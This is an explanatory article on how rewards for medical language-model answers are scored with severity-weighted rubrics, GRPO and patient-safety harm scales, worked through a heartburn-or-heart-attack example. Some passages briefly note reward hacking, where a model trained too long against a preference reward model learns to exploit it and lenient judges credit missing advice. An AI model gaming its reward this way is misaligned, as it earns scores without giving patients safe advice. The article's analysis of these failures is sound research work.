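# Weighting errors by severity of harm when rewarding medical advice from language models

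## How medical answers are scored and turned into rewards

Severity weighting scores answers so that an error counts for more the worse its consequences could be. Hospitals graded errors by their consequences long before developers began training chatbots. The practice is now relevant to medical language models because developers train them partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer, a procedure converts it into a single number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward answers more probable. Whoever designs that procedure has to decide how much each mistake lowers the reward. A score that only counted omissions would treat a missing sentence about diet the same as a missing sentence about calling an ambulance.

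### One patient, four answers

Suppose a 58-year-old writes that climbing the stairs gave them heartburn, that their jaw also aches, and that neither symptom has gone away. They ask what to take.

It may not be heartburn. According to Mayo Clinic's *Heartburn or heart attack*, exertion often brings on the "textbook" heart attack, and the pain may spread to the neck, jaw or back. Even experienced clinicians can't always tell the two apart from the patient's history and a physical examination, and Mayo Clinic advises anyone with persistent chest pain who isn't sure it is heartburn to call emergency services. So a good answer might run like this:

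> This may be coming from your heart and not your stomach. Call an ambulance now. Sit down and rest, and don't drive yourself. Shortness of breath would be a further warning sign. If doctors rule out your heart, smaller meals and no food shortly before bed may help with heartburn.

Three variants of this answer each make one change. The no-ambulance answer omits the second sentence. The diclofenac answer adds a recommendation to take diclofenac, an anti-inflammatory painkiller, for the jaw. The no-diet answer omits the last sentence.

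Diclofenac is a common drug, so the harm from recommending it needs explaining. *Cause-Specific Cardiovascular Risk Associated with Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs among Myocardial Infarction Patients* (Schjerning Olsen, Fosbøl and colleagues, 2013) used Danish national registries to follow people after a first heart attack. It started from the finding that nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs, the class that includes diclofenac, raise the rate of death and illness in such patients. The US drug regulator has asked for a boxed warning on the whole class apart from aspirin. The registry evidence is observational and concerns people who had already had a heart attack, not people in the first hour of one. It makes diclofenac a reasonable example of a harmful recommendation, but it doesn't prove that the drug kills people in exactly this situation.

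Calculating a reward requires a specific penalty for each fault, whereas a doctor can leave their relative severity vague. Omitting the diet advice should presumably carry the smallest penalty. It is harder to decide whether failing to mention an ambulance is worse than adding diclofenac, given that the diclofenac answer does at least tell the user to get help. It is also hard to decide how many missing diet tips are as bad as one missing ambulance.

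### Why no program can check the advice

Rewards are comparatively easy to assign in mathematics and programming, where a program can compare the final answer with the known one or run the code against a set of tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model using fixed rules for mathematics, code and logic. Some medical questions can be scored this way too, such as multiple-choice examination questions with an answer key. But *CLR-voyance* (Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues, 2026) points out that such checks cannot grade open-ended decisions about care, where almost every plausible action looks reasonable.

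The four answers in the heartburn case are hard to score because they have no final line to compare with an answer key. They also share nearly all their words, so a program that measured overlap with a reference answer would give them almost identical scores. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) write that a grader of such answers has to weigh factual correctness, completeness, relevance, safety and the quality of the reasoning all at once.

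One way round this is a reward model, a second model that learns from past judgements to predict how good an answer is. DeepSeek trained one for helpfulness, on 66,000 pairs of answers in which another language model had picked the better one, and one for safety, on 106,000 prompts whose answers were labelled "safe" or "unsafe". The safety labels don't record how harmful an answer is, so the no-ambulance answer and a slightly careless remark about antacids could both be labelled "unsafe". Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Rubrics as Rewards* that reward models trained on preferences also tend to rely on superficial features such as length and formatting. Guo and colleagues found that too many training steps against their preference-based reward could lead the model to exploit it, and used it only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage.

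Rubrics have spread as an alternative in training medical language models. A rubric lists criteria for one case, each with a point value. A language model acting as judge reads the answer and decides whether it meets each criterion. Because the point values are visible, physicians can dispute them.

Language models can write some of the rubrics instead of physicians. Gunjal and colleagues had one draft 7 to 20 criteria per prompt from a reference answer, then compared sources of rubrics by training models on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations that OpenAI published in 2025. On 1,000 held-out conversations, the model trained with physicians' rubrics scored 34.8%, and the one trained with machine-written rubrics scored 35.9%. The score was 32.0% when the language model drafted rubrics without reference answers, and 23.9% when a judge rated answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric.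 Rubrics therefore helped a good deal on HealthBench, but HealthBench also grades with rubrics, which may favor this method.

Models used as judges make mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several possible judges with the majority verdict of three leading models on answers to 1,000 medical prompts. GPT-5 agreed with the panel on 92.6% of criteria, the cheaper GPT-4o-mini on 82.9%, and the small open model Qwen3-30B-A3B on only 61.9%. Nearly all of Qwen's errors were too lenient, and in 37.1% of verdicts it credited something that the panel rejected. A judge that lenient could easily credit an answer for telling the patient to call an ambulance when it doesn't. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) compares its judge, GPT-4, with clinicians instead. The clinicians labelled 480 whole answers as safe or unsafe, and GPT-4 agreed with them on 88.8%.

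### The standard formula

Here is a rubric for the heartburn case. The criteria and points are invented for illustration, but the points use HealthBench's scale of -10 to +10.

| Criterion | Points | Good answer | No ambulance | Diclofenac | No diet advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the person to call an ambulance now | +10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Explains that the heart may be the cause | +6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
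| Tells the person to rest and not to drive | +4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Names a further warning sign | +3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gives diet advice for heartburn | +2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Recommends an anti-inflammatory painkiller | -10 | 0 | 0 | -10 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **25** | **15** | **15** | **23** |
| **Reward (total ÷ 25)** | | **1.00** | **0.60** | **0.60** | **0.92** |

The last row follows the usual rule, which Nagar and colleagues apply both in training and in evaluation:

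$$R=\mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i z_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right)$$

$w_i$ is the number of points for criterion *i*, and $z_i$ is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 if not. A criterion with negative points is "met" when the answer makes the error described. The denominator contains only the positive points, 25 in this case, so an answer that meets every positive criterion and avoids every error scores exactly 1. Penalties lower the score without changing this maximum. "Clip" means that any score below 0 becomes 0 and any score above 1 would become 1, though this fraction never exceeds 1.

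With these points, leaving out the ambulance and recommending the drug each lower the score by 0.40, five times the 0.08 lost for leaving out the diet advice. Those ratios follow from the points someone chose. Because the rule adds up the points, the diclofenac answer still keeps 0.60 for everything else it got right.

Small choices in the rubric can change the score a lot. HealthBench sometimes rewards an action and also penalises its absence. In *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) describe a rubric for a haemophilia patient whose blood pressure is dropping. It gives 10 points for telling the user in the first sentence or two to call for help, and deducts 10 for failing to direct the user to emergency help. The answer they examined earned 7 points for mentioning fluids, lost 10 for not directing the user to emergency help and got nothing for the rest.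 Its total was -3 out of a possible 25, or -0.12, which clips to 0. Adding the same kind of paired reward and penalty to the heartburn rubric would lower the score of the same no-ambulance answer from 0.60 to 0.20.

HealthBench applies this scheme at scale, with 5,000 conversations and 48,562 distinct criteria developed by 262 physicians. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a reimplementation in an open-source collection of model tests, illustrates the scoring with the example of a woman who is afraid of starting insulin. The rubric gives 7 points for instructions on safety monitoring and 6 for addressing the fear of needles. It deducts 8 for made-up clinical information and 2 for an overly technical explanation.

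*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* describes the benchmark's procedure as computing the fraction for each conversation, which can be negative, then averaging over all conversations and clipping only the average. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), which covers the benchmark's mental-health conversations, confirms that the reference implementation works this way. Ravichandran and colleagues instead clip each answer's score. If two conversations score 0.8 and -0.4, clipping the average gives 0.2, whereas clipping each score before averaging gives 0.4, because the negative score is raised to zero.

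Training runs also differ on whether to clip rewards. Nagar and colleagues clip every answer's reward, while *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) uses HealthBench's signed fraction as the reward for each answer. The choice matters in training because, with clipping, a reply that only recommended diclofenac would earn 0, the same as a blank page.

Some developers have the judge give one overall rating instead of adding up scores for each criterion. In this method, which Gunjal and colleagues call implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric, with each criterion labeled by importance, and rates the answer from 1 to 10. This did best overall in their experiments, but the rating doesn't show how much the judge deducted for a particular error, such as leaving out advice to call an ambulance.

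### From a score to a lesson

A reward of 0.60 doesn't by itself tell the training algorithm whether to encourage an answer or discourage it. That depends on what else the model could have written. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and which most of the medical experiments here use, settles the matter by comparison. For each prompt:

1. The model writes a group of *G* answers. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question. Medical runs have used fewer: 16 for Gunjal and colleagues, and 4 or 8 for Nagar and colleagues.
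2. The judge scores each answer, which gives rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. The result is the answer's advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

4. The algorithm makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. It limits how far a single update can push, and usually adds a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model.

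Suppose the four heartburn answers form one group. Their rewards of 1.00, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.92 have a mean of 0.78 and a standard deviation of about 0.18. The good answer gets an advantage of +1.21, the no-diet answer +0.77, and the no-ambulance and diclofenac answers -0.99 each. Training on this group therefore pushes the model towards leaving out diet advice, because the other two faults were worse. The same no-diet answer would have a negative advantage in a group where every other answer was perfect. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the advantage as "entirely about the relative value of a completion to its peers".

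Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer receives the same advantage. The diclofenac answer correctly says to call an ambulance, but this update makes that instruction less probable along with the bad recommendation. Training distinguishes the two only over many samples, where the instruction also appears in well-scored answers. If all the answers in a group score the same, the model learns nothing from comparing them, however dangerous they all are. That is why *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) puts variation between answers of different quality first among the properties that a reward needs. Dividing by the spread of the scores also rescales the gaps that the severity weights created.

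### Severity, likelihood and the rule for adding up

The severity of an error is how bad the consequence for the patient would be if the error took effect, and its likelihood is how probable that consequence is. *Non-Steroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs*, a review of the drugs' risks to the heart, reports that among Danish patients discharged after a first heart attack, high doses of diclofenac were associated with about one extra death for every 24 patients. Among people with no known risk factors, the figure was one in 77. The outcome is death in both groups, so the severity is the same, but the likelihood differs about threefold. A physician who cuts the diclofenac penalty from -10 to -6 because a single dose rarely kills anyone may well be making a sensible decision, but the penalty then mixes severity with likelihood.

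The likelihood that a model makes an error also matters. Nagar and colleagues report that their model triggered 1.30% of the rubrics' negative criteria, against 1.79% for GPT-5. The lower rate is an improvement, but readers can't tell from it whether the remaining errors were mostly clumsy phrasing or mostly recommendations of dangerous drugs.

The rule for combining errors can also change a score, even when severity and likelihood stay fixed. Mahmoud and colleagues define a reward that gives credit for each error avoided and divides by all the points, including penalty points. For the heartburn rubric, the denominator becomes 35, so the no-ambulance and diclofenac answers rise from 0.60 to 0.71 and the no-diet answer rises from 0.92 to 0.94. A blank answer earns 0.29 for not recommending diclofenac, compared with zero under the standard formula.

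## Harm scales from patient safety: what severity means and how well raters agree

The heartburn rubric's -10 for diclofenac is an invented number. Anyone who has to defend such a number can start from the scales hospitals have used to grade errors for about three decades. Three of these scales appear often in research on medical errors, and they measure slightly different things.

### Three scales

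The index for medication errors came out of American pharmacy. In July 1995 the United States Pharmacopeia, which sets standards for drugs, brought fifteen organisations together as the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP). Gallagher and Nadzam (2015), in *Two Decades of Coordinating Medication Safety Efforts*, describe how the council agreed on a definition of a medication error and then built an index that sorts errors by outcome. NCC MERP hopes the index will help hospitals track errors consistently. The current version, from NCC MERP (2022), has nine categories:

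| Category | What happened | Heading |
|---|---|---|
| A | Circumstances could have caused an error | No error |
| B | An error didn't reach the patient | Error, no harm |
| C | An error reached the patient and did no harm | Error, no harm |
| D | The patient needed monitoring to confirm there was no harm, or an intervention to prevent it | Error, no harm |
| E | Temporary harm that needed an intervention | Error, harm |
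| F | Temporary harm that led to a hospital admission or a longer stay | Error, harm |
| G | Permanent harm | Error, harm |
| H | The patient needed an intervention to sustain life | Error, harm |
| I | Death | Error, death |

Categories E, F, G and I require only that the error "may have contributed to" the outcome. Under a note to category B, an error of omission does reach the patient, so the missing ambulance advice cannot count as a near miss.

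The steps between the letters are uneven, and the index gives no basis for treating I as nine times as bad as A, or twice as bad as E. A and B record how far an error got, not how bad it was. H ranks above G, although a patient in H whose heart restarts after an electric shock may go home well, while a patient in G never fully recovers. Gallagher and Nadzam mention that in 2001 the council redrew the index as a circle with an equal area for each category, where earlier versions had listed them in descending order.

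The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) made a more general scale that covers falls, infections and surgical mistakes as well as drugs. It is part of the Common Formats, a set of standard definitions for reporting safety events. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2020), in *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses*, trace the formats to a 2005 law on patient safety and date the scale's five-grade version (1.2) to April 2012. Raters judge how the harm affects the patient's functioning and quality of life, and separately record how long it lasts.

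The World Health Organization (WHO) wanted terms that countries could share. Its World Alliance for Patient Safety convened a group to draft them, and the result was WHO's *The conceptual framework for the international classification for patient safety* (2009). WHO cautions that the framework "is not a classification" but a model of the information involved. Its degrees of harm have the same names as AHRQ's grades, with different tests behind them:

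| Grade | AHRQ, version 1.2 | WHO |
|---|---|---|
| None | No harm | No symptoms and no treatment needed |
| Mild | Few symptoms, or an injury that only means extra treatment, monitoring or days in hospital | Mild symptoms and little or brief loss of function, with minor treatment at most |
| Moderate | An injury that affects functioning or quality of life, short of the severe grade | Symptoms that need an intervention or a longer stay, or that leave lasting harm |
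| Severe | An injury that significantly interferes with functioning or quality of life | Life-saving or major treatment, a shorter life expectancy, or major lasting harm |
| Death | Death | Death that the incident probably caused or brought forward |

### From what happened to what could have happened

All three scales were designed to grade incidents that have already happened. Someone files a report, and a rater matches the patient's known outcome to a grade. An answer sampled during training has no patient and therefore no outcome, so the NCC MERP index, read literally, would put every error in a training run in category A or B.

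Patient-safety researchers had to grade potential harm long before chatbots existed, because an observer who sees a nurse hang the wrong infusion has to step in, which prevents the actual harm. Garfield, Reynolds and colleagues (2013), in *Measuring the Severity of Prescribing Errors*, reviewed 40 tools, 30 of which graded potential harm. Six studies had used or adapted the NCC MERP index for that purpose, although it wasn't originally designed for it.

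The simplest adaptation keeps the scale's wording but asks raters to assume that each error reached the patient. In *Incidence and Severity of Prescribing Errors in Parenteral Nutrition for Pediatric Inpatients*, Hermanspann, Schoberer and colleagues (2017) studied 118 errors in orders for intravenous feeding, all of which a pharmacist had caught. They asked three senior neonatologists to grade the errors on this assumption, and removed categories A and B because it ruled them out.

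Blandford, Furniss and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)*, reworded the harm categories for English hospitals. They redefined category G as an error that "would be likely to have" led to permanent harm, and changed the other harm categories in the same way.

The new wording solves one problem but creates another, because "likely" makes the grade depend on probability. Suppose that one in five people who send the heartburn message is having a heart attack. The no-ambulance answer would then probably cause no harm in any given case. A rater who applies the adapted wording literally should choose category C, "unlikely to cause harm", even though the answer leaves a fifth of its readers at home with a heart attack. Another rater might reason that permanent damage is likely if the heart is the cause, and choose G. The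 scale allows both readings, and Hermanspann and colleagues' supposition doesn't settle which to use, because it specifies that the error happened but not what followed.

One remedy is to ask raters for the probability of harm separately. The Nesbit score, which hospital pharmacists use to estimate how much harm their interventions prevent, has five values for the chance that an error would have hurt the patient: 0, 0.01, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6. Raters who also give a severity grade can record that an error could be fatal but rarely would be. An error that risks a fatal allergic reaction might get category I and 0.01, while one that reliably causes a day of nausea might get category E and 0.6.

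In practice the two ratings can collapse back into one. Wilkes, Zaal and colleagues (2021), in *A cost–benefit analysis of hospital-wide medication reviews*, graded 479 drug-related problems at a Dutch university hospital and read the Nesbit value off the NCC MERP category. Their total works out if C counts as 0.01, D as 0.1, E as 0.4 and everything from F upwards as 0.6:

$$127(0.01)+98(0.1)+81(0.4)+26(0.6)=59.07$$

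They multiplied these 59.07 expected harmful events by a flat €1,098.88 each. A heparin overdose (category F) and a missing antifungal drug in an intensive-care patient (category H) therefore each contributed about €659. This may be good enough for a hospital budget, but it would be a poor model for a reward because it uses the severity grade only to estimate the probability of harm, not to weight how bad the harm would be.

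*Validity and reliability of a method to estimate the potential harm* (2024) describes a more careful attempt, in which thirty doctors, nurses and pharmacists estimated how likely each of five levels of harm was for 50 medication errors. The researchers turned those estimates into a risk score from 0 to 10. The same judges also gave each error a single severity score on a 0-to-10 scale that Bryony Dean and Nick Barber published in 1999. The two sets of scores were almost perfectly correlated (R² = 0.99).

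That result is some evidence that splitting severity from likelihood won't change the ranking of errors. But the sample ran from trivial errors to fatal ones, and most sensible methods will rank errors in much the same order across so wide a range. The most likely explanation is that clinicians who are asked for a single number already factor likelihood into it. If so, a reward designer who treats that number as pure severity and multiplies it by a likelihood will count likelihood twice.

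The judges in *Scoring medication errors using a new system* had no full clinical history, so they were told to rate the consequences for "a typical patient". A chatbot often has even less information. But the typical patient may be the wrong one to picture for the heartburn message, because the danger is to the minority whose symptoms come from the heart.

### Risk matrices

Engineers who certify medical devices assess the severity of harm separately from its probability. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, defines risk as the combination of the two. DCB0129, the English health service's safety standard for makers of health software, applies this idea in a grid with five levels of consequence, from minor to catastrophic, and five levels of likelihood, from very low to very high. Each cell holds a risk rating from 1 to 5.

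The grid is easy to use, and it makes people discuss both quantities. It also produces some odd equivalences, such as giving a 3 both to a minor consequence with very high likelihood and to a catastrophe with very low likelihood. Consequence levels also depend on the number of people affected, so a single death counts as major and several deaths count as catastrophic. For a chatbot with millions of users, the severity of one piece of advice would then depend on how popular the product is.

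Louis Anthony Cox (2008) made the best-known case against such grids in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* His central complaint is that sorting risks into bands can rank them in the wrong order. Suppose likelihood is "low" below 10% and "medium" from 10%, and one severity band covers every loss from 30 to 100 points. An error with a 9% chance of a 90-point loss has an expected loss of 8.1 points, while one with an 11% chance of a 35-point loss has an expected loss of 3.9. The matrix ranks the second error higher, although the first has about twice the expected loss.

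Cox also showed that a matrix can do worse than ranking hazards at random when the severe hazards are mostly rare and the frequent ones mostly mild. One would expect this pattern from a well-trained medical model. Rating severity and likelihood separately is still sound, but grouping the ratings into coarse bands and combining them into a single rank causes problems. A reward can avoid these by using both numbers directly.

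### The heartburn answers on two scales

The table below shows grades for the three faulty answers on the adapted NCC MERP index and on AHRQ's scale, assuming that the patient is having a heart attack. The grades are illustrative, and another rater could dispute them.

| Answer | Assumed course | Adapted NCC MERP | AHRQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ambulance | The patient waits for hours and the heart is permanently weakened | G | Severe |
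| No ambulance | The patient's heart stops, a neighbour restarts it with a defibrillator, and recovery is complete | H | Moderate |
| Diclofenac | The patient takes one tablet, and hospital staff monitor more closely but find no injury | D | Mild |
| No diet advice | Nothing changes | C | None |

The scales classify the diet advice the same way but differ on nearly everything else. The extra monitoring puts the diclofenac answer in NCC MERP's category D, which counts as "no harm", but AHRQ's scale classifies it as mild harm. A reward that penalised only harmful errors would therefore penalise the diclofenac answer under AHRQ's scale but not under NCC MERP's.

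Of the two no-ambulance rows, the NCC MERP index ranks the cardiac arrest as worse because the patient needed help to stay alive, while AHRQ's scale ranks the weakened heart as worse because it continues to limit the patient's life. Most patients would presumably agree with AHRQ's ranking.

Those two rows also describe the same answer, and only the patient's imagined course differs. If the patient died instead, the answer would be at the top of both scales. So before choosing a scale, whoever writes the instructions has to tell raters which outcome to picture: the most likely one, the worst plausible one, or the one to expect if the dangerous diagnosis is correct. The last fits best when severity is judged separately from likelihood, as it is here.

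### How well raters agree

Most of the agreement studies report Cohen's kappa or a close relative, which corrects for agreement by luck:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which raters agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often they use each grade. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0.

Correcting for chance agreement matters a great deal when harm is rare. In *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England*, general practitioners reviewing 3,447 cases agreed 92.9% of the time on whether there had been avoidable harm, but kappa was only 0.12. From those two figures, the agreement expected by chance works out to about 92%, because nearly all the cases involved no harm. The practitioners and the study team agreed on only 69.0% of the 335 cases they compared, but kappa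 was higher, at 0.37. GPT-4's 88.8% agreement with clinicians on whether answers were safe is also a raw percentage, so how impressive it is depends on how many of those answers were unsafe.

Raters agree fairly well when they use the NCC MERP index. In *Interrater agreement with a standard scheme for classifying medication errors* (2007), 101 users of a US database of medication errors graded 27 scenarios, with a kappa of 0.61. The researchers randomly gave them the index alone, a paper flowchart or a computerised one, and the format made no difference to agreement. Merging the nine categories into six raised kappa to 0.74, so some of the disagreement was between neighbouring categories that raters could hardly tell apart.

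Raters agree somewhat less when they use AHRQ's scale. *The reliability of AHRQ Common Format Harm Scales* (2015) reports kappas of 0.51 for version 1.1 and 0.47 for version 1.2, from surveys of quality and safety managers at about 100 organisations. In three of the nine scenarios, fewer than 60% of respondents chose the same grade. Those using version 1.2 had trouble telling moderate harm from the grades on either side of it. In *Reliability of a rating scale to measure severity of adverse healthcare events*, nine trained clinicians graded 400 cases and also reached a kappa of 0.51. They agreed most about death and least about mild harm.

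Front-line staff agree with one another less than patient-safety specialists do. Abbasi, Adornetto-Garcia and Johnston (2015) found relatively poor agreement among nurses using AHRQ's definitions. Lee and colleagues asked 287 Korean nurses to grade nine scenarios on a scale that took much of its wording from NCC MERP, and found a kappa of 0.21. Nearly all the nurses had received patient-safety training, mostly through lectures and leaflets.

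More specific training does seem to work. For *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system*, pharmacists graded the same patient records and discussed every difference before they began grading for the study. Their kappa on severity was at least 0.76 when they began and 1.0 a year later. These figures show that a small team can learn to apply one convention, though a team trained in another hospital might learn a different one.

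Almost all these raters read descriptions of events whose consequences were at least partly known. Potential harm looks harder to grade. Garfield and colleagues found that one older scale had a kappa between 0.67 and 0.89 for actual harm and between 0.32 and 0.37 for potential harm, though the figures come from separate studies with different raters. Hermanspann and colleagues had three neonatologists grade the hypothetical harm of 118 errors. They were unanimous on only 23, all in category C, which means no harm. On another 27, each chose a different category. One of these was a potassium overdose of 43%, which they put in C, D and F, anywhere from no harm to a stay in hospital. The lack of unanimity on any error above category C is a problem for weighting dangerous errors.

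### What averaging fixes

Dean and Barber (1999), in *A validated, reliable method of scoring the severity of medication errors*, expected individual judges to differ, so they worked out how many were needed for a stable severity score. Thirty professionals from four British hospitals scored 50 errors from 0 (no effect) to 10 (death). Sixteen of the errors came from published cases with known outcomes, which served as a check on the scores. Dean and Barber then separated the variation due to real differences between errors from the variation due to the judges. They wanted at least 80% of the variation in the final scores to reflect the errors themselves, and averaging four judges' scores achieved this.

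The standard formula for averaging shows what this implies about a single judge. If one judge has reliability $\rho_1$, the mean of $k$ judges has reliability

$$\rho_k=\frac{k\rho_1}{1+(k-1)\rho_1}$$

If four judges are just enough for a reliability of 0.8, one judge would give about 0.5 and ten would give 0.91. The 2024 study of risk scores found that three judges were enough, both for its own method and for Dean and Barber's. The nine clinicians using AHRQ's scale had a kappa of only 0.51, but a projected reliability of 0.85 when more than two of them rated each case. Both figures can be true because kappa in its usual form treats a difference between mild and moderate as complete disagreement, whereas the reliability of a mean depends on whether raters put the cases in roughly the same order.

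Averaging reduces noise that differs from judge to judge, but not a bias that the judges share. Williams and Ashcroft (2009), in *Medication errors*, asked 40 staff at an English hospital to grade nine errors on the national severity scale. Nurses and pharmacy technicians had mean scores of 23.6 and 25, while pharmacists and doctors both had 19.4. Averaging more doctors' scores would estimate doctors' views more precisely without removing this difference between professions. Dean and Barber, by contrast, found that profession didn't affect reliability, so the size of this problem is uncertain. It still matters for HealthBench, whose criteria came from physicians alone.

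Averaging can also produce a grade that few raters chose. When Lee and colleagues asked nurses to grade a mislabelled specimen, 110 called it moderate harm, 66 severe harm, and 103 a sentinel event, the grade for errors that may have contributed to a death. Numbering the grades in order and averaging gives "severe", the least popular of the three. The nurses probably disagreed about whether anyone would notice the wrong label in time. Adding a sentence to the scenario might have settled that, but surveying more nurses wouldn't have.

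A stable score on one scale also does not carry over to another. The ECLIPSE team planned to have local staff grade its infusion errors with the adapted NCC MERP index and four judges grade them with Dean and Barber's scale. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.36 across 155 errors. Nearly all of those errors were minor, which lowers any correlation, and the two groups of raters had different information. Garfield and colleagues judged only two of the 40 tools they reviewed acceptably reliable and valid: Dean and Barber's scale and a six-category version of the NCC MERP index. They disclose that one of the reviewers had helped create Dean and Barber's scale.

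This suggests having at least three or four clinicians score each serious criterion used in a reward, telling them all to assume the same outcome, and keeping their individual scores. If a criterion gets scores of 2, 2, 9 and 9, it should be rewritten before a model is trained on the average of 5.5.

### The scales on language models' output

In *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge*, Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023) had clinicians assess how Med-PaLM, an early medical model from Google, answered 140 consumer health questions. The clinicians rated the extent of possible harm separately from its likelihood, which avoids the confusion over "likely". But the scale for extent had only three levels, with death and severe harm together at the top. Counting harm of any severity, the clinicians judged 5.9% of Med-PaLM's answers potentially harmful, compared with 5.7% of answers by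 other clinicians and 29.7% of answers by the model Med-PaLM was built on.

Studies of patient messages rated death separately from severe harm. In *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages*, Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024) had radiation oncologists review GPT-4's draft replies to simulated questions from cancer patients. In 11 of 156 assessments (7.1%), the reviewer thought the draft could cause severe harm if sent unedited, and in one (0.6%) that it could cause death. The harmful drafts mostly misjudged how urgent the situation was, much as the no-ambulance answer does.

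When raters compare the harm in two sets of summaries, the result can depend on whether they score each error or the whole summary. *Physician- and Large Language Model–Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (Williams, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) compared summaries by physicians and by a language model, with reviewers scoring potential harm from 0 to 7. The average error was about equally harmful in both, at 1.35 for the model and 1.34 for the physicians. But the model made 2.91 errors per summary and the physicians 1.82, and when reviewers scored whole summaries, they rated the model's as more harmful, at 0.84 against 0.36.

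Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) based the approach in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* on medical device certification. Clinicians checked 12,999 sentences in notes that a model had written from consultations. They found invented content in 1.47% of the sentences and classed 44% of those inventions as major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. Two grades are crude next to NCC MERP's nine, but raters can probably apply them more consistently, and they separate out the errors that most need a heavy penalty. In NOHARM, a benchmark built from real requests for specialist advice, physicians rate the harm of taking or omitting each individual action.

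## Errors of omission and errors of commission

The no-ambulance answer contains an error of omission, because it fails to recommend something the patient needed. The diclofenac answer contains an error of commission, because it recommends something that does the patient more harm than good. Scoring either error takes clinical judgement, but with an omission the judge also has to notice something that isn't in the text.

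### Borderline cases

Plenty of bad advice doesn't fit either definition neatly. If an answer to the heartburn message says "see a doctor if it doesn't settle", a lenient judge might credit it for mentioning a doctor, but a patient who follows it stays at home. *Omission of nursing care in hospitalization units* defines omitted care as care that hospital staff delay or fail to provide, wholly or in part. By that definition, the vague answer is an omission because it doesn't tell the patient to call an ambulance. The benchmark in *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) gives half credit for a partial answer.

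The nursing definition also helps classify a referral that delays care, such as telling a patient with chest pain to "book an appointment with a cardiologist next week." Under this definition, the delay is an omission of urgent care. The advice could also be classed as a commission because it is a recommendation, but that would require deciding whether it does more harm than good, which depends on the alternative. The appointment is better than taking an antacid and forgetting about the pain, but much worse than calling an ambulance.

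Advice that names a drug without a dose is harder to classify, because the consequences depend on the reader. One example action in NOHARM is to start nitrofurantoin, an antibiotic for bladder infections, at 100 mg twice a day for five days. If the answer is only "start nitrofurantoin", a physician will supply the dose and duration, but a patient with a leftover packet might take too much. The harm would then come from following the advice.

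A warning can also be useless if it comes too late in the response. If the advice to call an ambulance is in the ninth paragraph, after dietary advice, a judge that reads every word will mark the criterion as met, but a frightened patient may never read that far. To address this, the HealthBench rubric for the haemophilia patient included a criterion that the call for help appear in the first sentence or two.

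A single decision can be both an error of omission and an error of commission. In another NOHARM example, a patient had a severe reaction to nivolumab, a cancer drug. The better answer recommends withholding the next dose, and the worse one, from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, recommends giving it under close monitoring. If a list includes both "withhold the dose" and "give the dose", the worse answer could be penalised twice for one mistake. NOHARM has rules for linked options, such as equivalent antibiotics, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these rules simplify how decisions depend on each other in real care.

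### An omission needs a list

Every answer leaves things out. A good answer about heartburn doesn't mention flu vaccination, and nobody would call that an error. Deciding which omissions are errors requires a list of what the answer should have said.

The heartburn rubric has five positive criteria, so an answer can make at most five omissions. If a physician added a sixth, that the answer should tell the patient to unlock the front door for the ambulance crew, all four answers would contain a new omission, including the one that scored 1.00. Commissions depend less on the rubric, because a reader can spot a dangerous recommendation that no one anticipated but can't identify an omission without saying what should have been there.

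A finding such as "most of the model's errors are omissions" depends partly on the list used to count omissions, because anyone can raise the count by writing a longer list. How NOHARM compiled its lists is therefore as important as its results.

### How NOHARM rates actions

Wu and colleagues started from 4,356 electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which primary care physicians asked specialists questions. They narrowed these to 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, and changed details such as exact ages and laboratory values so that nobody could identify the patients. The clinical problems are real, but the wording isn't verbatim. For each case, specialists picked ten small changes, such as an extra item of medical history, that don't affect the right advice. The resulting 1,000 variants test whether a system's advice stays stable.

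To build the lists, the researchers asked eight language models for good and bad recommendations on every case, which produced 17,278 options. A physician merged near-duplicates with the help of two models, leaving 4,249 actions, or about 42 per case. An action that none of the eight models suggested was unlikely to reach the list, and answers could not lose points for omitting an unlisted action.

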